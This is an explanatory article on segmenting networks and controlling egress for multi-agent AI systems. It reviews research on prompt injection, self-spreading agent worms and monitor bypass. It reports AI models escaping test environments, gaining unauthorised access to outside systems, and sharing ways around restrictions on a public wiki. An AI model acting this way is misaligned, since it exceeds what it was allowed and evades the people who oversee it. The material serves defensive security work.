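# Network segmentation and egress control for multi-agent AI systems

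## What do segmentation, egress control and mediated channels mean for AI agents?

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows traffic between them only where a rule permits it. Egress control limits which outside destinations a program may contact, and how. Where the work still requires a connection, engineers can make it a mediated channel, in which a component the program does not control checks each message before passing it on. These are established security practices for ordinary computers and servers. They matter for AI agents because agents run commands, open web pages, send messages and edit records, and nearly all of these actions cross a network at some point.

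*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software runs the command, sends the web request or changes the database, so an engineer can put a check there. Operators often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. If the sandbox has an open network connection, it protects little beyond the machine it runs on.

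### Twenty-four agents on one open network

Suppose a company runs 24 agents, in three groups.

| Group | Agents | Work | What the work requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agents | 10 | Read web pages and incoming email, write summaries | The web, the mail server, a way to hand summaries on |
| Coding agents | 10 | Write and test software | The code repository, an internal store of software packages |
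| Records agents | 4 | Change entries in the customer database | The customer database |

All 24 agents are on one open network, where any agent can connect to any other, to every company server and to the internet. The work requires very few of the 276 possible pairs of agents to communicate.

Now one reading agent opens an email from a stranger that contains an instruction for the agent, and the agent follows it. The network lets this agent contact 23 other agents, the code repository, the package store, the database server and any address on the internet. It has no password for the database, but four agents on the same network have database access and accept requests from other agents. The reading agent could get a copy of the customer table by messaging a records agent, then send the copy out through its own internet connection. It could also message a coding agent and get an unwanted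 change into the company's software.

This weakness long predates language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that networked computers generally accepted each other's messages as valid, on the questionable assumption that the other machine was secure. He warned that a malicious user who controlled one node might compromise the entire network. The 24 agents trust each other in the same way, and a stranger can now try to take control of one by sending it an email.

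The company has the advantage of owning every agent in the example, so it can set rules for the whole system. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. Once the company's agents start dealing with suppliers' and customers' agents, it can set rules only for its own side.

### The same company with most paths closed

Each connection in the example links an agent to another agent, to the internet, or to a production system, meaning a live system that users or the business depend on (here, the customer database). It helps to distinguish these three types because they carry different risks. A connection between agents can pass on a bad instruction. An internet connection can let hostile text in and private data out. A mistake made over the database connection can change a customer record.

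The company's engineers first segment the network, giving each group of agents its own zone. If agents can still communicate freely within a zone, 96 of the 276 pairs remain open. The engineers then set the firewalls between zones to default-deny, which blocks every connection unless a rule permits it. The permitted destinations and operations form an allowlist. The coding zone's allowlist could be as short as two entries, the code repository and the package store.

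The engineers remove the direct route to the internet and install a proxy, a server that makes outbound requests on an agent's behalf and can refuse them. This does little to limit the coding agents' work. The reading agents are harder to restrict this way because their job is to open pages that nobody listed in advance.

The engineers put a gateway, a component that authorises each call, in front of the customer database. The database now accepts connections only from the gateway. A records agent can correct one customer's address through the gateway, but the gateway refuses requests to export the whole table. The reading agents still have to send summaries to the other groups, which they do over a separate mediated channel. One proposal for such a channel, the sidecar, places a small enforcement process beside each agent.

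Some of these controls have to check more than the destination address. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a messaging platform, where a rule that permits the platform permits messages to both harmless and malicious accounts. The paper therefore recommends limiting which accounts an agent may contact as well as which domains. Its ideal is one set of egress controls across browsing, APIs, messaging, email, shell commands and added skills, and it names only one agent, NemoClaw, with network filtering at that level. There is also little research on egress control. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper in its network egress control category.

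### Two threats

The stranger's email is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker gives the text to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves. Indirect injection works because the operator's instructions and the retrieved content reach the model together, without a clean separation between them. Filtering the input and marking off quoted material both help, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not yet consider them reliable. They advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

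The company's ten reading agents process text from strangers all day. The coding agents also do this, though less obviously, whenever they open the documentation for a project someone else wrote.

The other threat does not require an attacker. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, point out that an agent operating as intended may still disclose information in the wrong context or do more than the user asked. Suppose an employee asks a records agent to remove one duplicate customer, and the agent goes on to merge every similar-looking entry in the table, which its database access allows.

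The clearest real cases come from safety tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (the Hugging Face intrusion). In each of the three incidents, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration inside that environment. It also described a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately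 given it access.

In September, SecurityWeek reported a fourth Anthropic incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic's first scan had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch that contained the January incident.

These were cybersecurity evaluations, and in the three July cases and the Institute's case the testers had intentionally run the models without their cyber safeguards. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often office agents would behave this way. They are still relevant to network controls, because the models used an open path to the internet to go where they had no permission to be. That path was open by accident in the July cases and by choice in the Institute's case. The late discovery of the fourth incident is also a reason not to rely on reading logs afterwards as the main defence.

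### Why the rule belongs outside the model

A rule in the prompt, such as "Never contact the customer database", is easy to add but weak protection. It is weak against prompt injection because the rule and the attacker's text are in the same input, and the model may follow either one. Even without an attacker, the rule's author may not have foreseen the case, or the model may follow the rule in one run and not in the next. Tran and colleagues describe such guardrails as norms "enforced by the very entity being protected".

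A firewall, by contrast, compares the source and destination of a connection with its list of rules, so the wording of an email cannot change the result. It blocks the misled reading agent and an overeager one alike, and the engineer who wrote the rule did not have to predict which would attempt the connection.

A respectable objection from network design is the end-to-end argument of 1984, often shortened to "keep the network dumb". It recommends putting functions in the machines at the ends of a connection and leaving the middle simple. Tran and colleagues reply that the argument supports relying on the endpoint only where the endpoint alone can do the job correctly and completely. An agent that a stranger can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks. Their reply seems right about whether to allow a connection at all, but it is less convincing about the content of a permitted message,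 which the network may lack the context to judge. They also concede that plain connectivity rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one.

Their remedy is a second check that weighs a message's purpose and sensitivity. They note that an attacker might still defeat that check by manipulating the context the agent supplies to it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) raises a related problem with using one model to monitor another. The monitor runs outside the agent, but its input includes the text of the action it judges, so hostile text may reach the monitor too.

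Practitioners give much the same advice, although several of them sell products that implement it. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio told US agencies to enforce access at the network level, authorise specific connections and block the rest, and not to rely on instructions to the AI as guardrails.

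### The older principles

Anderson's 1972 report also gives a standard for judging an outside check. It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to test completely.

His example of failure was a computer of the time, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, even when acting for a user. The operating system was also too large to serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

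A language model that checks its own actions does no better. Text in its input can change its behaviour, nothing forces it to apply its rules before each action, and nobody can test it completely. The check therefore has to be outside the model, but *Ring-0 by Default* adds that an agent can still bypass it by taking a path it does not cover. *Kairos* (2026) describes the case that matters most for the ten coding agents. Many defences inspect the agent's declared tools, such as its browser, so they miss any connection opened by a script that the agent writes. *Kairos* puts its monitor at the edge of the sandbox, where a connection looks the same whether it began with a tool call or with a script.

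*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Default-deny is the network form of the principle they called fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Their reason was that mistakes in a list of permissions are noticed sooner. If the company's engineers forget to list the package store, the coding agents' builds fail and somebody complains that morning. If the engineers instead kept a list of forbidden sites and forgot one, everything would keep working and the gap might stay open for years.

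Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a dependable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts that remember an earlier decision. If the company withdraws a records agent's access at noon, a gateway must not keep using an approval it stored at nine. Another principle, least common mechanism, advises designers to share as little as possible between users, because any shared mechanism could carry information between them. In the example, the package store is such a mechanism because all ten coding agents use it, and the zones do not separate them there.

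Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and helps engineers decide where to put firewalls. People are tempted to lend agents an employee's login, which can carry more permissions than the agent needs. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gave an example of narrower permissions in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026): an agent that sorts support tickets can read the queue but write only routing and labels.

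Thakker also said plainly that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy that keeps the password away from the agent will stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. In the example, the four records agents must be able to change customer records, so anyone who misleads one of them can change those records too. How many records they can change, and how fast, depends on what the gateway allows in a single call.

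## How do attacks and unwanted behaviour spread between agents?

In the example company, the stranger's email reached one reading agent. It can affect the other 23 agents only if something carries the instruction or its effects across the network and another agent or system acts on what arrives. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, separate these two conditions because they call for different defences. Developers can train a model to reject bad instructions from other agents, whereas closing a network path keeps the instruction from arriving.

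Researchers borrow terms from epidemiology to describe this spread. An agent is infected when it has taken up the unwanted instruction or behaviour, a hop is the step from one agent to the next, and a worm is text or software that causes itself to be copied. The infection is in the text the agent works from, not in the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training), so an operator can usually remove it by restarting the agent with clean files.

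### Four routes

Direct messages mostly carry instructions, such as the misled reading agent's request for the customer table. An instruction spreads further only if the receiving agent accepts the message as legitimate and passes the instruction to another agent. Agents often reword the instructions they pass on, so the text can change at each hop.

Agents can pass instructions or false data to each other through shared memory and files, even when they run at different times. A coding agent could leave an instruction in a project's notes on Monday, and another could read it on Thursday. The instruction spreads only if the second agent loads the file and follows it. Some agent software makes this easy by loading certain files into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies this kind of spread and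 finds that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one. Computer security usually assumes the opposite, but a model may obey whatever it reads.

Shared credentials can spread an attack by passing on access. If all four records agents use one database password and one of them discloses it, whoever receives it can do anything in the database that the four agents can. No other agent has to be misled, because the database accepts the password. The attack can spread further if this access exposes more passwords. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list access tokens with overly broad permissions as a typical precondition for an attacker to move from one service to another.

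A shared service, such as a package store, a wiki or a message board, can spread attacks and unwanted behaviour between agents. It can also spread a technique that one agent discovered and others copy because it helps with their own tasks. The material spreads only if other agents fetch and use it. Installing software may be enough, because the installer can change an agent's files without the model ever evaluating the text. If agents can write to the service, they can also reach each other through it when the firewall blocks direct connections between them.

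A more conventional worm needs no agent on the target machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of a worm driven by a language model in an isolated virtual network. The worm looked for vulnerabilities in other machines, tried to gain administrator access and started copies of itself there. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying until one succeeded. Blocking connections to the target machine would have helped, but running a better-trained model on it would not have.

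### The early experiments

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one of the first worms for language-model applications, Morris II, in 2024. It spread between email assistants that look up stored messages when they write new ones. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II could make an assistant forward a poisoned email but gave the attacker no lasting control over the assistant. The worm stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved that email.

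Two other studies from 2024 used simulated groups of agents. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a compromised agent in Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* copied a malicious prompt and sent it to connected agents. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues put a jailbreak image, one manipulated to get a model to ignore its safety rules, into one agent's memory, and it spread as the agents met in pairs. The paper's title claims that a single image could jailbreak one million agents, though the agents were simulated.

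*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the memory systems in this early work stored incoming text and images verbatim, so ordinary software did the copying and no agent had to be persuaded to pass anything on. That makes the results more relevant to shared memory than to conversation between agents.

By 2025 researchers were also testing the side effects of defences. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues simulated a small group of agents running a chemical plant, and malicious instructions spread from agent to agent over several hops. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found that defences which reduced the spread could also make the agents worse at working together. Wu and colleagues also describe CORBA, an attack that spreads through instructions that look harmless but set agents sending each other pointless messages until the whole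 system stops doing useful work.

### A worm in widely used agent software

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat platforms. They put several OpenClaw agents on one computer, with separate files and a simulated chat channel as the only connection between them. They tested each combination of five models, three ways of delivering the worm and three harmful actions 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

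A trial counted as a success only if the target agent wrote the worm into its own configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and included the worm in its reply to a later, ordinary prompt. 63% of trials succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains of up to five hops to see how far the worm would travel without further help.

| How the worm reached the next agent | Full success, average of five models | Average chain length, out of 5 hops | Success at each hop in the chains |
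|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| An add-on package from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| The text itself, in a direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The chain results appear to come from MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model and the one that complied most often. That would explain why the success rate at each hop is higher than the five-model average.

Direct messages travelled the shortest distance because the agents reworded them. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions grew vaguer. The web page and the package stayed the same however many agents passed on the link or the recommendation. This is probably the study's most useful result for a network engineer, because blocking direct messages closes the least durable route but leaves the others open as long as every agent can reach the same marketplace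 or website.

The worm also succeeded more often when it could try again. It succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54% of trials on the first attempt and in 78% within three attempts. A model's refusal rate in a single exchange can therefore overstate its resistance to a sender that can keep messaging it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested OpenClaw's built-in controls. Restricting or disabling shell commands prevented all the harmful actions, so the success rate fell to zero under the three-part definition. But the worm still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials (79% without the restriction) and spread onward in 70% (76% without it). In the example company, a reading agent that cannot run commands could therefore still pass the worm to a coding agent that can.

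Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped both the harmful actions and the spread, because changes to the configuration file never reached the real copy. Zhang and colleagues tested for spread with a new prompt in a fresh channel, so this result only applies to infections that outlast a conversation. A sandboxed agent with an open message channel might still pass on a bad instruction during the conversation in which it arrives.

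### Does the connection pattern matter?

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how an idea spreads through a team of six coding agents. They gave one agent a system prompt containing the idea and a drive to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. The other five took programming tasks from a queue and shared a workspace. In one arrangement, the first agent could message all five. In the other, it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, a separate model read each agent's memory file, and the agent counted as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

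The ideas spread much less when the infected agent had a single contact, because they usually failed at the second hop, though they still got through in some trials. The researchers had developed the planted text on the fully connected team, so a version developed for the narrower arrangement might have spread more. The five clean agents also continued to share files, so the test restricted the infected agent's messages but did not segment the team. The result does support limiting how many other agents an exposed agent, such as one of the company's reading agents, can contact directly.

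*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares how unsupported claims spread under different patterns of connection between agents, with no defence in place. It reports a reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. An outbreak tends to grow when this number is above one. Changing the connection pattern alone moved it across that threshold, from 0.86 on a ring, where each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours, to 1.21 on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections. It is uncertain whether the same would happen with instructions to act, since an agent may repeat a false claim more readily than it deletes a file.

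*From Spark to Fire* (2026) compares star, chain and fully connected networks, but its choice of measure causes a similar difficulty. Its calibration experiment ran 20 trials of each pattern, with five agents and five rounds of messages, and used a random, meaningless codeword to trace the spread. This shows clearly where text travels, but gives little evidence of how an agent would respond to a harmful instruction.

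Papadopoulos and colleagues used a different set-up to study longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the researchers erased the conversation, kept only the agents' files, and paired any newly infected agent with a clean one. Instructions to take a specific action, from creating an advertisement to deleting a user's files, spread at a fairly constant rate after a small drop at the second hop. Instructions to hold a belief often changed along the way, sometimes until little of the original idea was left, but the altered text kept spreading.

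The infection spread more often when agents stored the text in a file that loads into the system prompt at every start. Of the infected agents, 88% had done this, and they passed the infection on in 55% of their next meetings. The other 12% had stored it in ordinary files and passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they did not notice the instruction after starting up, or dismissed it, and so never tried to spread it. Making the automatically loaded file read-only would therefore prevent much of the spread in this set-up without changing the network.

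Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to make an instruction to steal secrets spread between agents, which is the test most directly relevant to the credentials route. After several attempts, they could not get it to spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, but they had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. None of the experiments described here measures how far an attacker gets with a shared password once one agent has leaked it. That probably depends more on the password's permissions than on the model.

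### Unsafe methods without an attacker

In the studies described so far, the researchers planted the harmful text themselves. Wu and colleagues ask what would happen if one agent found a prohibited shortcut during ordinary work and another agent then came across it. They wrote 20 scenarios covering jobs such as software releases, finance and medical communication. In each, the agent could take a prohibited action or complete the task safely, and a protected log recorded what it did.

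Wu and colleagues found that the four main models in their test took the prohibited action in 0 to 5% of scenarios during normal tasks. They then gave each model the record of a half-finished task in which another model, with weakened safety training, had already investigated the case and was about to take the prohibited action. The only new instruction was to continue, and the models took the action in 40 to 95% of scenarios. A direct request for the same action produced harm 5 to 45 percentage points less often, depending on the model.

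The low rate in normal tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a group of connected agents will do. But the test presents the unsafe plan in an unusually persuasive form, as the agent's own unfinished work. Most agents receive plans from others as messages or files, and a message from another agent would carry less authority. The test also ran each scenario only once, and no agent passed anything to a third. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a chain reaction.

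They also looked for paths along which such a method could travel. They examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, from 15 public code repositories, in which separate runs were not supposed to communicate. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, runs each task in its own container, but by default the containers joined the same network. The researchers put a file in one container and read it from another, which stopped working when they disabled the receiving container's network. The same kind of connection failed with Harbor, which creates a separate network for each project.

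The researchers supplied the network address themselves without involving a model, so they showed that the path exists but not that agents would find it. Still, the result shows that separate containers on a shared default network are not segmented. Wu and colleagues found possible paths above the network level too. In WebArena, a set of browser tasks, separate browsers can connect to the same applications with shared account settings, so one run could leave text that another would read.

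### Do newer models resist better?

More capable models often resist better, but there are large exceptions. In the coding team, the idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In the chains of paired agents, Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to instructions to carry out an action.

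GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 rejected a plainly objectionable idea but often accepted an action presented as useful maintenance, so testing whether a model rejects such ideas is a poor guide to whether it will reject such actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also developed most of their planted text against Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models may have resisted partly because the text did not transfer to them. That explanation is less likely for Sonnet 4.6, because the researchers tried and failed to develop harmless action instructions specifically for it.

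Zhang and colleagues also found a wide range, from 40% full success with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Even 40% would be unacceptable for an agent with access to a customer database.

The studies found different results for warnings in the system prompt. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading patterns of thought, the spread through the chains stopped. They tried to develop new text to defeat the warning, but the spread remained blocked, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Zhang and colleagues tested three increasingly specific sets of safety instructions taken from OpenClaw users. Under the most specific set, the agent was never to change its own files because of a message, a web page or an add-on, yet attacks still succeeded 37% of the time, down from 65%.

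The models, warnings and attacks all differed, so it is hard to say which explains the gap. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the warning and the worm were in the same file, the agents often followed whichever had the more concrete steps.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There is much less evidence of worms spreading between agents outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their usual method also failed in a local imitation of Moltbook that they built. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted text. The researchers had moderate success only after adding an installation script that overwrote the agent's standing instructions,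 which removed the need to convince the agent.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews evidence up to August 5, 2026 for an attack in which a dormant instruction sits in many agents until a later message activates it. It finds experiments demonstrating the parts of this attack, and real incidents involving some of them, but no public case of the complete attack. It also warns that a worm spreading through unmodified software in a laboratory is not evidence of uncontrolled spread on the internet.

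There is more real-world evidence of agents sharing unwanted methods. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents exchanged information on an improvised message board. Wu and colleagues also cite a reconstruction of the revision history of DSEWiki, a public wiki, which found about 18,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. It is less clear how so many agents came to use the same wiki. They may have told each other about it, found it independently or received the same hint in their task materials.

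Settings that let a worm spread are common, at least among people who publish their configurations. Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub in April 2026, including 36 backups of users' settings and 14 active deployments. None of those 50 had enabled the sandbox or restricted commands. Of the 36 backups, 29 required authentication from anyone calling the agent, but this doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already accepted. People who publish their configurations may be less careful than others, so these protections could be more common among users overall.

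Real deployments also differ from the test systems in ways that would probably slow a worm. Zhang and colleagues expect constant traffic from people and other agents to make a malicious message less prominent, and a human might notice a strange request to change a configuration file. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with a task spread infections less, mainly because the task distracted the infected agents. Most of the experiments also used the same model for every agent and left the communication channel open throughout. They show what can happen on an open path, but they provide very little evidence about how a network with segmentation and egress control would perform.

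Worms may be rare at present for a simpler reason. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in most current teams all the agents share one machine, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to that machine and gains nothing by infecting the others. They expect this to change as companies deploy specialised agents with different permissions. In the segmented version of the example company, a stranger who wants to change the customer database would have to send an instruction through the reading agents' summaries and hope that a records agent follows it.

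## How much does removing connections slow or stop the spread?

Engineers can work out what closing a connection achieves by drawing the system as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if text or files from the first can reach the second. Direction matters because influence may run only one way. For example, a coding agent may read a summary without sending anything back. If every agent in the example company can contact every other, the 276 pairs produce 552 arrows, two for each pair.

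Such a graph gives two measures, reachability and the epidemic threshold. Reachability is the set of agents an infection could reach from a given starting point over any number of hops. It gives the worst case and ignores how likely the spread is. The epidemic threshold accounts for likelihood, and is how contagious an infection has to be to keep itself going.

### The threshold

Yang Wang and colleagues published the standard result in 2003, and Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, set it out more fully in 2008. They divide time into short steps. In each step an infected machine infects each of its neighbours with probability β, and somebody cleans the infected machine with probability δ. A cleaned machine can catch the infection again, much like an agent that an operator restarts with clean files but otherwise leaves as it was. The infection dies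 out if

β / δ < 1 / λ1

where λ1 is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. This matrix is a table with a row and a column for every machine, a 1 where a connection exists and a 0 elsewhere.

λ1 describes how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If 24 agents are fully connected, every route can continue to any of 23 other agents, so each extra hop multiplies the number of routes by 23, and λ1 is 23. The infection crosses each link with probability β, so it grows by roughly βλ1 per step while cleaning removes it at the rate δ. It keeps going only if βλ1 is larger than δ.

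The proof depends on a simplification. With 24 agents, each either infected or clean, the system has about 16.8 million possible states, and an exact calculation would have to follow all of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead tracked one probability per machine and assumed that the infections of neighbouring machines are independent. They tested the result by simulation on six networks, including a map of internet routing and a graph of email at the company Enron. Every machine started infected, and each simulation ran for 10,000 steps and 100 repeats. The infection died out below the threshold and survived above it. (In theory it always dies out eventually in a finite network, but above the threshold this could take longer than the age of the universe.)

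*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extended the result to many other infection models, including those where recovery gives lasting immunity, and λ1 was again the only network property that mattered. Researchers still use the definition, for example in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026).

### The 24 agents worked through

The table compares four ways of connecting the company's agents. The last two columns use a simpler infection, in which each infected agent has a single 20% chance of infecting each neighbour and then stops spreading. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analyse this one-pass model in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*.

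| Arrangement | Ordered pairs open | λ1 | Threshold for β/δ | Average number the first agent infects | Average total infected, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 552 | 23 | 0.043 | 4.6 | 23.7 |
| Three zones of 10, 10 and 4 | 192 | 9 | 0.11 | 1.8 in a zone of ten | 6.8 in a zone of ten |
| Six closed groups of four | 72 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| One hub with 23 others | 46 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 4.6 from the hub, 0.2 from any other agent | 5.6 from the hub, 2.1 from any other agent |

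Suppose an infection has a 1% chance per hour of crossing any one link. For it to die out in the full network, operators would have to find and clean more than 23% of the infected agents every hour. In groups of four, more than 3% is enough. Limiting how often agents may message each other, which Chakrabarti and colleagues call throttling, caps β, the chance of crossing a link, so slower cleaning is enough.

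The three zones that the company's engineers set up earlier are too large, at least if the infection passes on 20% of the time. In a zone of ten, the first agent infects 1.8 others on average, and the outbreak spreads to most of the zone. In a group of four, it usually stops after one or two agents. Draief and colleagues prove that when every agent in a network has the same number of links and βλ1 is below one, an outbreak that starts with one agent infects at most 1/(1 − βλ1) agents on average, including the first. This limit is 2.5 for the groups of four. The true average total is lower, at 1.8, because the limit includes some routes that visit the same agent twice. The reading agents have no reason to message each other, so the engineers could close the links inside their zone with little disruption.

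The number of links alone is a misleading guide to how easily an infection spreads. The hub arrangement has fewer links than the six groups, 46 against 72, but a lower threshold for spread. An infection can go from the hub to any of 23 agents and then has only one way back, so the number of routes grows by a factor of 23 every two hops, or an average of about 4.8 (the square root of 23) per hop. The starting point also matters a great deal in the hub arrangement, because an infection that starts in an outer agent usually fails to reach the hub and goes no further.

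A change can also score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two tightly connected groups joined by a single go-between. Removing the go-between is the most useful cut available, because an infection that starts in one group can then no longer reach the other. Yet it lowers λ1 by only 0.03, from 6.80. This is about twice the effect of removing an ordinary member but still less than half a percent, so the threshold hardly moves.

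### Where the calculation misleads

The hub row assumes that the hub is an agent, which must be infected before it can pass anything on. If the hub is instead a message server that forwards everything it receives, it cannot be infected, but text from every agent reaches every other agent. The graph then has all 552 arrows again, and λ1 returns to 23, although the firewall rules would still show only 46 connections. A wiki that all the agents can read and write has the same effect. The arrows therefore have to show where content can travel, including along transitive paths, where an agent can use a permitted service to reach something it cannot reach directly, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

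A one-way chain causes the opposite problem. If agent 1 can send only to agent 2, agent 2 only to agent 3, and so on to agent 24, an infection can't return to an agent it has left. λ1 is zero, so by the threshold test no infection can sustain itself, however contagious it is. But one pass down the chain can still reach every agent, depending on the chance of infection at each hop. At 20% per hop, the infection practically never reaches the last agent. At 96%, the rate per hop that Zhang and colleagues measured for add-on packages, it would reach the last agent 39% of the time. λ1 is also zero when one reading agent sends its summaries to all 23 others, yet a single bad summary reaches them all in one hop. For one-way pipelines, reachability is therefore the measure to use.

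The independence assumption is hard to defend when all the agents run the same model, because a text that works on one will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, one malicious text in five works on every agent and the other four work on none. The average chance per link is still 20%, and the first agent in a group of four still infects 0.6 others on average. But all four agents now become infected 20% of the time, compared with about 8% if the infections were independent. In both the full network and the hub arrangement, all 24 agents become infected 20% of the time. The number infected then depends on the size of the group and not on the pattern of links inside it, because a text that works on every agent spreads to the whole group. This is a good argument for closing a boundary completely where the work allows it, and possibly for running different models on either side.

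The threshold also depends on how an infected agent uses its remaining links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two assumptions. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, removing links lowers the risk as the table shows. If each sender instead divides a fixed total budget of messages among its contacts, removing one contact means the others receive more messages. The paper proves that, under this second assumption, the threshold is the same for every network in which all agents are equally susceptible and each has someone to send to.

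Repeated attempts could undo the benefit for the groups of four. If the infected agent tries each of its three contacts three times, and each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of infecting each contact rises to 49% and the average number of new infections rises from 0.6 to about 1.5, above the threshold of one. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated attempts succeed more often, so an engineer who removes links should also limit the messages on those that remain. The infection still cannot reach more than four agents, because the group is closed.

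### Worms on the internet

Computer worms are the best-studied case of closing network paths to contain something that copies itself. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how well filters could have contained it. Each infected computer in the simulation tried ten random internet addresses per second. The researchers varied how quickly the filters reacted, what they blocked and where on the internet they were placed.

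They judged each defence by its result after 24 hours in the 95th-percentile case of at least 100 simulations. Some outbreaks grow much faster than average because the worm happens to find several vulnerable computers early, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. The averages in the table above don't account for such fast outbreaks.

Moore and colleagues first assumed that every computer took part in the defence. Filters that blocked the addresses of infected computers held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if they reacted within 20 minutes. Filters that recognised the worm's content could take up to two hours, since one sample was enough to block every later copy. Against a worm ten times as fast, even limiting the infection to 10% required address filters to react within 3 minutes and content filters within 18.

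The results were much worse when only some networks had filters. Moore and colleagues mapped the computers infected by the Code-Red worm onto 11,582 networks and assumed that content filters took two hours to react. With filters at the edges of three quarters of customer networks, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

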